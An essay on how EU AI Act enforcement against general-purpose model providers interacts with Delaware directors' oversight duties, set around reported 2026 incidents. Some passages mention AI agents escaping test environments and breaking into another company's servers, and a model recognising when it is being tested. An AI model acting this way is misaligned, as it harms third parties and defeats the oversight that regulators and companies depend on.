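On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the same position.

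The directors of OpenAI and Anthropic could reasonably have left the August letter to the general counsel and asked for a summary, but the November questions deserved a board discussion because they concerned specific events at their companies.

### Evaluating the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself after consulting the AI Board. It can do this to assess compliance when the company's answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

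The Commission can demand more access than most companies will have given any outsider. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules and came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access can extend to source code, model weights, the hosting infrastructure and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission may also tell the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

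Turning off logs while outside experts handle the weights could weaken the security that Article 55 requires. The Commission must specify the technical means and conditions of access, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the company can propose safer arrangements. The company can also object if it doubts an expert's independence. It should raise these points early and in writing, because the Commission could still fine it for using security as a pretext to refuse access.

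A board committee should ask the safety team what the evaluators are likely to find. If the team already knows of a serious weakness, the company should start fixing it before the evaluators get access.

### Measures, interim orders and commitments

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but that part of the article does not mention Article 55. The Commission can request mitigation of a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It therefore apparently cannot request new safeguards without first evaluating the model, although it can fine a company for breaching Article 55 without an evaluation.

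The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model does not depend on a prior evaluation. The Act requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A company could argue that withdrawal without an evaluation was disproportionate, but its directors shouldn't assume an evaluation will come first.

In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, on the basis of a prima facie breach (one that appears from a first look at the evidence). A provider might reasonably argue that the Act authorised the Commission to write detailed arrangements for proceedings, not to give itself a new power. But EU courts presume that the regulation is valid until they annul or suspend it, so a board that ignored an interim order because it expected to win later would be taking a serious risk.

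A company can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, under which companies often end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law. That will appeal to most boards. But the commitments turn a vague duty to mitigate risk into a precise promise with a deadline, and a director who lets the company break it has fewer excuses. Before approving an offer, directors should hear from the engineers who would have to carry out the commitments.

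### Time limits and access to the file

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and consider the company's reply. The company has at least 21 days to reply and can use up to 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. It can ask for more time, but a board that meets eight times a year may not meet before the deadline, so it should decide in advance which committee will approve the reply.

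The company cannot see the Commission's file until it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents cited in them, with other parties' business secrets removed. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see almost everything else in the file, but they may not tell their client what it contains. The directors therefore have to rely on those lawyers' judgment of how strong the case is, and should get that judgment in writing.

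The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct was continuing, the period starts when it ends. Each request for information restarts the period, up to a maximum of ten years, and time spent in the EU courts does not count. If a breach ends on 1 September 2026 and the AI Office requests information about it on 1 March 2027, the Commission can impose a fine until March 2032, and further requests could extend the deadline to September 2036. Companies should keep board papers on Article 55 at least that long.

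A second set of procedural rules was still in draft in autumn 2026. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission published the draft on 12 October, took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt it by the end of the year. The draft is easy to confuse with the first set because it has similar provisions on time limits and access to the file, but it covers AI systems, not models. A developer that sells its own chatbot could face both procedures at once, so its lawyers would need to check which procedure each letter concerns.

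### The AI Office's capacity

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Of these, 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if both teams did nothing but supervise 30 companies, they would have little more than two people for each. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

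The AI Office is small and has to choose its targets, so it is probably more likely to take enforcement action against a famous provider than a minor one. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The office also gets help from its expert panel, whistleblowers, and companies that build on a model and can complain about its provider.

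The office's actions in its first four months are better evidence than its headcount. It sent requests within weeks of gaining its powers, followed up on individual incidents and, if Bloomberg is right, was preparing formal proceedings by December. Fines may still be years away. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. At the same pace, a case opened in December 2026 would end in late 2028.

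### How serious a warning each step is

A letter from a regulator can be a red flag, and it is a stronger one the more specific it is to the company, the closer it comes to finding a breach, and the more warnings preceded it. Abbott Laboratories, a health-care company, had thirteen federal inspections and received four formal warning letters in six years before it paid $100 million over quality failures. In 2003 a federal appeals court, applying Illinois law but drawing on *Caremark*, held that the directors' inaction over that period could amount to bad faith, a conclusion that one inspection would hardly have supported.

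| Step | Strength as a red flag | What the board should ask | What it should decide | What it should record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions to many providers | Weak | Who checked the answers, and did they reveal a gap? | Which executive signs the reply | The deadline, the reply date and any gap |
| Questions about an incident at the company | Moderate | What happened, when did staff know, and could it happen again? | Whether to pause the activity or hire an outside investigator | The known facts, the remedy and who is responsible for it |
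| Request for access to the model | Moderate, or strong if earlier answers were inadequate | What will the evaluators find? | Which conditions of access to propose, and what to fix now | The Commission's stated reasons and the security advice |
| Opening of formal proceedings | Strong | Does independent counsel think the company is complying? | Which committee takes charge, and whether to offer commitments | The advice and the directors' reasons for accepting it |
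| Preliminary findings of breach | Very strong | Which findings are correct? | What to correct at once and what to contest | A response to each finding |
| Interim order or request for measures | Very strong | Can the company comply in time? | Whether to comply or ask a court for suspension | The date of compliance or of the court application |
| Final decision finding a breach | Strongest | Has the conduct stopped? | How to stop it, and whether to appeal | Proof that it stopped, or the court order that allows it to continue |

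The first row needs a qualification. A routine questionnaire reveals little about the company, but while preparing the reply, the company may discover that staff skipped required tests. That discovery is a strong red flag even if the AI Office never writes again. The second set of August letters was also less routine than its long list of recipients suggests, because the AI Office chose those companies for something they had not done.

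Management should know in advance which letters must go to the directors. Morrison & Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* suggests making a regulator's inquiry one of the events that trigger a report to the board. It also advises that minutes record briefly that directors discussed the problem, asked questions and told management to act. Minutes that say only that the board "noted" the preliminary findings would help a plaintiff more than the directors.

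### Four ways to respond

Most boards will comply, at least in part, and the business judgment rule gives them wide latitude in deciding how. They can accept the AI Office's view, offer commitments or propose a different safeguard that achieves the same result. They also need to check that the company does the work. If they approve a plan and then neglect it, the plan is worse evidence against them than having no plan, because it proves that they understood the problem.

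A company that disagrees can contest the Commission's case, first in its written reply and then in the EU courts. It normally has two months and ten days to challenge a decision in court. Suing does not suspend the decision, so the company must comply unless the court grants a suspension. Article 93 uses the word "requests", but the Commission can fine a company for ignoring one, so directors should treat them as orders. Qualcomm had a suspension while it fought the Japanese regulator, and an AI developer's board should want one before it lets disputed conduct continue.

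Withdrawing the model from the Union is also lawful. Enriques and colleagues think that only companies close to the supply-chain directive's revenue threshold could realistically escape it by selling less in Europe. The AI Act is easier to escape, because a developer can withdraw one model and keep selling the others. The directors should compare the lost revenue with the cost of compliance. The withdrawal must also cover apps and other companies' products that use the model, and the directors should check that it does. If the company has published the weights, it cannot get back downloaded copies. Withdrawal also does not end liability for earlier breaches, and the AI Office can keep asking about them.

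Delaware law forbids the remaining option, which is to keep the model on sale while knowing that the company is breaking the law. A shareholder could bring a business-plan claim without having to prove that the company's reporting system was poor. An excellent system would make the claim easier to prove, because it would show exactly what the directors knew when they decided.

### Where disagreement becomes deliberate violation

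In 2017 TransUnion, an American credit bureau, agreed to an order from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau over how it marketed credit scores. The agency concluded that TransUnion was violating the order and sued it in 2022. Shareholders then sued the directors in Delaware. Vice Chancellor Lori Will dismissed their case in *In re TransUnion* (2024) because the alleged facts did not suggest that the directors had knowingly let the company break the law. According to those allegations, the board had followed management's efforts to comply and knew that the company disputed the agency's view. The agency dropped its own suit in February 2025.

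Morrison & Foerster draws a more cautious lesson from the case, stressing that directors must follow up on what they learn from their reporting system. That is correct, but TransUnion's directors won. A regulator's accusation, even a formal one, does not by itself make directors disloyal for disagreeing with the regulator.

The directors in *Massey* also led a company that disagreed with its regulators. Its chief executive, Don Blankenship, thought he knew more about mine safety than the regulators did. But a Massey subsidiary had pleaded guilty to safety crimes after an earlier fatal fire, violations had continued, and the plaintiffs alleged that management put production ahead of the safety rules. Strine thought the plaintiffs had a plausible claim, and wrote that directors have "no room to flout the law governing the corporation's affairs". If they dislike a law they can lobby to change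 it, but until it changes they must try in good faith to comply. He was ruling on a request to block the company's sale, which he denied, so no court ever decided whether the directors were liable.

TransUnion's board oversaw an effort to comply and disputed whether it was enough, whereas Massey's management, if the allegations were true, did not accept that it had to make the effort. For an AI developer, the evidence of that difference will usually be in documents written before the dispute began. Legal advice that predates the conduct is much better evidence of good faith than an opinion commissioned after the Commission's letter. The lawyers must also have known all the facts, and the company must have told the AI Office what it told its own board. A company is not disputing the meaning of "adequate" in good faith if it tells the AI Office that its testing was adequate while its safety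 staff write to one another that it was not.

The decision is harder when counsel says the company's reading is arguable but probably wrong. Delaware law sets no specific chance of success below which an argument is too weak. Directors who honestly rely on such advice are unlikely to be acting in bad faith, but each further warning weakens their position. The sensible course is to follow the stricter reading while contesting it, unless compliance would do serious damage that the company could not reverse.

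The incidents of summer 2026 have already led to a dispute over whether the Act applies to models still in testing. Some lawyers argue that it does not, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Article 2(8) supports them because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources add that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

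Both the AI Office and the developers have a reasonable argument about the exclusion, which does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The AI Office could say that an agent breaking into another company's servers is operating in those conditions, while the developers could say that an accidental break-in does not count as testing. The Commission's position is also not entirely consistent, since its guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run. If a model was already on sale in Europe when the company tested it, the exclusion would help the company much less.

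A board could adopt the narrower reading on good advice without acting in bad faith. But that reading would not excuse conduct it doesn't cover, such as failing to secure a model after release. The dispute also gives directors no reason to leave the test environment unrepaired, because hacking another company can break American law as well. The board could no longer rely on the narrower reading if the EU courts rejected it in a final ruling.

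### Pressure from Washington

The US government may urge American directors to resist these rules. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to add to the tension. Trump had already told officials in a February 2025 memorandum to consider tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital taxes on American companies.

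None of this legally conflicts with Article 55. A tariff would put pressure on European governments, but it would not forbid a developer to evaluate its models or answer the AI Office. The company may lobby in Washington and Brussels, ask for diplomatic help and criticise the Act in public while obeying it. Directors may also consider the politics when deciding whether to settle early or contest a decision, but they may not stop complying because they expect a trade deal to remove the rules.

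A letter from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is closer to law. On 21 August 2025 he warned thirteen technology companies that they might violate the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices, if they censored Americans, or weakened Americans' privacy or security, to satisfy a foreign government. The foreign laws he had in mind included the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft received the letter, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not.

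The FTC Act binds these companies, while the letter only gives the chairman's view of how it might apply. Most of Article 55 does the opposite of what he complains about, by requiring companies to make their models more secure. But the two laws could still conflict if a developer sends the AI Office American users' conversations after promising them confidentiality, or if it reduces the risk of manipulation by changing what its model tells Americans about politics. The developer can usually avoid the first conflict by removing personal details and the second by limiting the change to Europe. Directors should ask for advice on both statutes before the company replies or changes the model, and keep that advice with the board papers.

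No American law in force in early December 2026 appears to punish a developer for complying with Article 55. A Senate bill from March 2025 would forbid some companies to comply with certain foreign rules, but it concerns sustainability and is not law. Such a law for AI is quite conceivable, because the EU has had a similar one since 1996 that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. If Congress passed one, a developer might have to withdraw its models from Europe to avoid breaking either US or EU law.

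Export controls are the more immediate danger. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce briefly restricted exports of two Anthropic models. If a similar order were in force when the AI Office requested access to a model's weights, the company could need an American licence to hand them over. Letting the AI Office test the model in San Francisco might not avoid this, because American export rules can also cover showing controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the country. The company should apply for the licence at once, tell the AI Office why it needs more time, and offer whatever access the order still allows. The directors could not lawfully override the American order, and a documented attempt to satisfy both governments would be strong evidence of good faith.

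An official may also phone the chief executive and suggest that the company stop cooperating with Brussels. The general counsel should ask for the request in writing, with its legal basis. If it has no legal basis, the company's lobbyists should handle it, and the deadline for replying to the AI Office doesn't change.

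## How a Delaware court would judge the board

Suppose the Commission fines the American developer in the earlier example €1.5 billion, the maximum for its turnover of €50 billion, for failing to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The developer is a listed Delaware corporation with nine directors. It pays the fine, and a pension fund that owns some of its shares wants the directors to repay the money.

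The judge would have no precedent about AI. On 14 May 2026, Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) wrote in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim based on AI risk. Akerman lawyers wrote the same in Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, and no such ruling appears to have followed by early December. The closest case is a derivative suit in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs say Alphabet's directors ignored signs that the company was misleading the public and unlawfully training its models on creative works, images and voiceprints, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. So far the suit is only a complaint, and it concerns copyright and biometric privacy, not Article 55.

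Matera (2026) argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI changes how directors prove their good faith but does not change the legal standard. That is probably right, so ordinary oversight cases are a fair guide to how a Delaware court would rule.

### Getting the board's papers

The fund would start by asking for documents. Under section 220 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, a shareholder can inspect a company's books and records after sending a written demand under oath. The demand must have a proper purpose and describe the records with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. Investigating wrongdoing is a proper purpose if the shareholder has a credible basis for suspecting it, and a Commission decision would surely provide one. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, the shareholder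 can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection.

Until 2025 the statute did not define "books and records". Courts usually granted access to minutes and board papers, but Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) notes that they sometimes also allowed inspection of directors' and officers' emails and text messages, as in *KT4 Partners v. Palantir* (2019). Companies disliked this, and Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) says disputes over emails and texts dragged on for months and came to resemble the exchange of evidence in a full lawsuit.

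In March 2025 Delaware replaced the undefined phrase "books and records" with a list of nine categories. An oversight plaintiff would mainly want the minutes of board and committee meetings, and the materials directors received "in connection with actions taken" by the board or a committee. The list sets no time limit for board minutes, so the plaintiff could ask for all minutes since the company first discussed the AI Act. According to Faegre Drinker's *Stockholders Demanding Corporate Records*, the new rules govern demands sent after 17 February 2025, so they would apply to any suit over Article 55.

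A court can order records beyond the list in two situations. If the company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce their "functional equivalent". For any other record, such as an email, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is essential, which is hard to do without having seen it. In *Moran v. Unation, Inc* (Wright, 2025), a Chancery magistrate granted a former chief executive nearly everything he asked for under the new rules, but the company had not defended the case.

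Potter Anderson's *2025 Year in Review* reports that the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the 2025 legislation in February 2026. Wright explains that the challenge was to other parts of the legislation, so the ruling did not test the limits on inspection. Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Signals Flexibility in Section 220 Actions* describes a later 3–2 decision in which the court left room for evidence that emerges after an inspection demand. A shareholder who sent a demand when the Commission opened proceedings might therefore be able to use the Commission's later findings.

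The right to inspect also covers a subsidiary's records if the parent could obtain them by using its control of the subsidiary, unless the law governing the subsidiary lets it refuse. This matters for a group like OpenAI's, where the provider is an Irish company.

The fund has few other ways to get evidence before the judge decides whether the case can continue. In June 2025 the shareholders suing over the Boeing door plug asked to use documents that the parties to a parallel federal case had already exchanged. The Court of Chancery refused, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Reaffirms Bar Against Discovery to Plead Demand Futility*.

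Board papers can also hurt the shareholder who obtains them. Before handing them over, the company may insist that all of them count as part of any later complaint. The shareholder then cannot quote an alarming slide and leave out the next one, where management explains its response. Morris James describes a 2023 case, *Newman v. KKR Phorm Investors*, in which the oversight claim failed because of the company's own records. Missing papers can help the shareholder, however. Duane Morris reports a ruling that if a company fails to produce a document it would be expected to have, the court may infer that the event the document would have recorded never happened.

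### Whether the directors could judge the claim themselves

The fund must next show that asking the board to sue would have been pointless. Since *United Food v. Zuckerberg* (2021), Delaware judges have disqualified any director who gained a material personal benefit from the misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability, or lacks independence from somebody who gained such a benefit or faces such liability. The fund has to disqualify at least half the board, which here means five of the nine directors.

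The court considers whether the directors in office when the shareholder sues could judge the claim impartially. A Commission investigation could take years, and several of the directors who ignored the problem may have retired by the time the company pays the fine. Their successors could be impartial, and the suit might fail for that reason alone.

The 2025 legislation also made directors' independence harder to challenge. In June 2026, the Court of Chancery applied the legislation's new presumption of independence for the first time, dismissing a suit over pay in *Ayers v. Foley*. The presumption protects directors of listed companies whom the board has found independent under stock exchange rules, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144* (Simmerman, Sorrels and colleagues, 2026). *Chancery Provides First Interpretation of Recently Amended DGCL Section 144* (Ra,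 2026) adds that the director must not be a party to the challenged transaction. It is less clear how the presumption applies to a complaint that directors did nothing. It probably matters less there, because plaintiffs in oversight suits mostly rely on the directors' own likely liability.

### How strictly judges read these claims

In 2023, B. Riley Financial, a Delaware corporation, helped buy out the shareholders of Franchise Group, which ran chains such as The Vitamin Shoppe. Franchise Group's head, Brian Kahn, was a friend of B. Riley's founder, Bryant Riley. B. Riley invested $216.5 million and combined earlier loans to Kahn's firm into a note for about $201 million. In November 2023, a co-founder of the investment firm Prophecy pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that had hidden $294 million in losses, and the press soon named Kahn as a co-conspirator. Franchise Group went bankrupt a year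 later. B. Riley wrote down about $490 million, and a shareholder, Michael Marchner, sued B. Riley's nine directors.

Vice Chancellor Lori Will dismissed *Marchner v. Riley* on 30 March 2026. Marchner had argued that the board lacked adequate controls, but his own complaint described external auditors, outside lawyers and an audit committee that met regularly. Although an auditor had found weaknesses in the controls, Will held that having a flawed system is not an utter failure to have one.

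Marchner also said that the directors "should have" known about out-of-date financial projections and risky loans. Will required specific facts showing that the directors actually knew of misconduct and consciously failed to act. The warnings Marchner listed concerned credit and valuation, which are business risks. When evidence of Kahn's alleged fraud emerged, the board had two law firms investigate. The alleged fraud was at Prophecy, an outside company whose compliance the directors had no duty to monitor.

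The defendants conceded that three of the nine directors could not judge the claim impartially, so Marchner had to show the same of only two more. He pointed to a shared college fraternity, a Facebook friendship, old joint board seats and directors' fees of about $400,000 to $1.3 million. The court found none of this enough, partly because Marchner had not alleged that the fees were material to the directors who received them.

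This was an easy case for the directors because it was essentially about a bad investment. An AI developer fined under Article 55 has broken the law in its own business, so its directors could not use the point about Prophecy. But they could use most of the other points, and a complaint alleging only that they "should have known" about skipped evaluations would almost certainly fail.

Some claims survive. In January 2026 Chancellor Kathleen McCormick refused to dismiss claims against certain directors and officers of eXp World Holdings, an estate agency group. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support*, the defendants allegedly knew of reports of sexual assault and failed to respond in good faith. Nominal or superficial action may not be enough in such a case.

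### Causation and the fine

A red flag must also suggest misconduct similar to what later harmed the company, and the directors' inaction must be a proximate cause of that harm, as Zurn (2026) held in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. Boeing's board had received reports about unapproved parts, poor tool control and debris left in aircraft, but the complaint did not connect any of these with the missing bolts that let the door plug blow out.

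If the Commission fined the developer for inadequate safeguards against cyberattacks, a memo about skipped cyber evaluations would probably be closely enough related to the breach, but one about a late copyright summary would not. The fund would also have to argue that an attentive board could have prevented the breach. That is fairly easy if three more weeks of testing would have been enough, and much harder if nobody knew how to make the model safer. Bongiorno and colleagues point out that it is often difficult to tell why an AI system behaves as it does, which complicates monitoring. Directors could still be at fault if they had learned that the monitoring was failing, for example because the model could tell when it was being tested.

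No Delaware decision appears to settle whether directors must reimburse the company for a European regulator's fine. In principle they should, because the company would still have the money if they had done their duty. The shareholders in *Stone* sued over fines and penalties of $50 million, and Meta's shareholders later sought to recover, among other losses, the $5 billion it had paid the Federal Trade Commission over privacy.

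Elsewhere, it is less clear that a company can recover a fine from its directors. In *Safeway v. Twigger* (2010), the English Court of Appeal refused to let a supermarket chain recover a competition penalty from its former directors and employees, because the law had made the company itself responsible. In February 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice whether EU law prevents companies from recovering cartel fines from their managers. A ruling against recovery would not bind a Delaware judge, but defence lawyers would cite it and could argue that a fine loses its deterrent effect if the company can pass it on.

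Delaware courts have been unwilling to let directors defend themselves by pointing to the company's own guilt, as in *Stewart v. Wilmington Trust* (2015), so they would probably treat the fine as recoverable. A court might still have to decide whether to deduct what the company gained. If skipping the evaluations had saved €200 million, the directors would argue that the net loss was €1.3 billion. Accepting that argument would credit them with the profits of lawbreaking, which is hard to reconcile with *Massey*.

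### Who would actually pay

B. Riley's charter has the usual clause protecting directors from damages for carelessness. Marchner alleged in his complaint about misleading public statements that the directors had acted "willfully or recklessly". Even that wording weakened his case, because recklessness is a breach of the duty of care, and the clause covers such breaches.

Officers have less protection than directors. Since 2022, Delaware companies have been able to exempt senior officers from damages for carelessness in some suits that shareholders bring for themselves, but not in derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf. A general counsel whose gross carelessness led to a misleading reply to the AI Office could owe damages even if the directors did not, though the board would normally decide whether the company sued.

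Delaware law lets a company pay directors' legal costs in a derivative suit if they acted in good faith, and advance the money while the case continues. The company cannot pay the damages, because they are owed to the company itself, but insurance can cover them. Policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but often only once a final judgment has established it. Directors who expect to lose therefore have a strong reason to settle while the insurer will still pay. Shareholders have a similar reason, because few directors could personally pay much of a €1.5 billion fine.

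The largest oversight cases have settled. A suit over Boeing's two fatal 737 MAX crashes settled for $237.5 million and governance reforms, and *Duty of Oversight* (2026) calls it one of the largest derivative settlements ever. The $8 billion privacy claim at Meta went to trial on 16 July 2025, perhaps the first oversight claim involving a public company's director to do so, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The parties settled the next day for what turned out to be $190 million, or about 2.4% of the claim. The Meta trial began before Blue Bell's but produced no judgment.

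A settlement as large as Boeing's would recover less than a fifth of a €1.5 billion fine. For most directors, the more likely personal consequences are several years of litigation, a damaged reputation and trouble finding another board seat.

### A board that signed and never checked

The examples below compare three possible boards for the company, assuming the court accepts that directors must oversee compliance with Article 55 and that it is a central compliance risk.

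One board voted to sign the Code in 2025 and never discussed it again. Management wrote a Framework and, each year, an assessment of whether staff had followed it. The latest assessment listed two releases that had gone ahead without the planned tests. Nobody sent it to the directors, and they never asked for it.

The fund would plead, as the shareholder did in the Blue Bell case, that the directors made no good-faith effort to monitor the risk. It would seek the minutes and committee papers, hoping to find nothing in them about the Framework. The company would point to its signature of the Code and its safety staff, but these show what management did, and similar evidence did not defeat the claim against Blue Bell's board. A claim of the same kind survived in the Teligent case, although Mondaq's account shows that the court applied a test that was easier to meet.

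An active audit committee would be a much better defence. If the committee was responsible for legal risk and heard even a short yearly briefing on the AI Act, a judge following *Marchner* could well decide that the oversight system was poor but real, and dismiss the case. If the papers record no oversight, the claim would probably survive a motion to dismiss and then settle. The signature would make little difference, because it suggests that the directors once meant to comply but also that they knew a yearly assessment should exist.

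### A board that refused and closed its gaps

Another board refused to sign the Code and had independent lawyers compare the company's measures with Article 55. The lawyers found nine gaps. A committee gave each gap a deadline, checked progress every quarter and closed eight. Management built new safeguards for the ninth, cyber offence, but they did not work well enough, and the Commission fined the company.

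The fund would present the gap analysis as nine red flags. The judge would also read the quarterly reports, which would probably end the case. Boeing's directors learned from reports that staff were still wrongly certifying production steps and that new training and tools had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn found no bad faith because the same reports described management's continuing work on the problem.

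Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on competent experts. Matera warns that this does not cover blind reliance, so the committee should have questioned the lawyers and asked for updates. In the case that Duane Morris describes, the court drew inferences in the shareholder's favour even though the company had said that the missing papers either did not exist or were privileged. A board can avoid this and still keep legal advice confidential if its minutes record that the directors received advice and what they decided, but not what the advice said.

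A court would very probably dismiss this suit, even though the company had refused the Code and paid exactly the same fine.

### A board that refused and ignored a warning

The last board also refused the Code. In March 2027 the general counsel wrote to all nine directors that the company had not properly evaluated its new model for cyber offence, that this breached Article 55, and that fixing it would delay the release by two months. The board "noted" the memo, according to the minutes, and the company released the model on schedule.

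The fund would plead that the directors consciously ignored a red flag. If the records showed that the directors went ahead because a delay would reduce sales, the fund would add a business-plan claim. Both claims depend heavily on the memo, and the company might try to withhold it. Section 220 covers materials that directors receive in connection with "actions taken", and the company could argue that noting a memo is not an action. No court appears to have ruled on this argument, which would protect inactive boards the most. A judge could reject it by treating the board's approval of the release, if it gave any, as the action. The fund could also argue that it has a compelling need for a specific document mentioned in the minutes.

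The company would also claim privilege because the memo is legal advice, but that may fail too. In a 2014 case about alleged bribery at Walmart's Mexican business, the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders inspect privileged papers because they had shown good cause. The Commission might also have obtained the memo during its investigation and quoted it in the published decision.

With the memo in evidence, the claim would very likely survive dismissal. The fund's case is much stronger because all nine directors received the memo. If it had gone only to a committee of three, the fund would have needed to disqualify two more directors, which Marchner failed to do. The case would then almost certainly settle. If it did not, the directors would need good evidence from the time showing that they had honestly disagreed with the general counsel. Without it, the court could find that they acted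 in bad faith, and the insurer might refuse to pay.

Signing the Code changes which documents a company produces and how the Commission treats it, but a Delaware judge would decide the case on what the directors knew and what they did about it. If both boards had signed, the memo would be just as damaging to this one, and the board that closed its gaps would still probably win.

### Whether this rewards paperwork

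A critic could say that the court never asked which company had the safest model, so the diligent board's model might have been the most dangerous of the three. Boeing, for example, created a safety committee after the 737 MAX settlement. The committee met at least 23 times in two and a half years, but a door plug still blew out of one of the company's aircraft, and the volume of reports then helped the directors win in court. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to assign responsibility clearly, make sure problems reach them and record their engagement as it happens, but a cynical board could keep the record and neglect the rest.

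Enriques and colleagues have a similar worry about the European supply-chain directive. It requires companies to design a process but doesn't prescribe results, and they accept that compliance could become box-ticking. They see directors' liability as part of the remedy because it gives directors a reason to take the process seriously.

The best reply to the critic is that the suit decides only whether the directors were loyal. The company has already paid for its unsafe model, and the AI Office is much better placed than a Delaware judge to decide whether a model is safe, because it can test models. If directors were liable whenever the safeguards failed, they would be insuring the company against a risk that nobody yet knows how to remove, and sensible people would decline the job. Written records also don't always help directors. The board that ignored the general counsel would lose mainly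 because of a memo and one word in its minutes.

The objection is still partly right, and the 2025 amendments made it stronger. Lawyers draft or review most minutes, and a judge who sees only the formal papers will struggle to tell a real discussion from a staged one. The messages in which engineers call the testing a waste of time would be better evidence, but shareholders can now rarely get them before a judge decides whether the case may continue. The Commission can request them from the company. If it quotes them when it explains a fine, shareholders will have evidence they probably could not have obtained under section 220.
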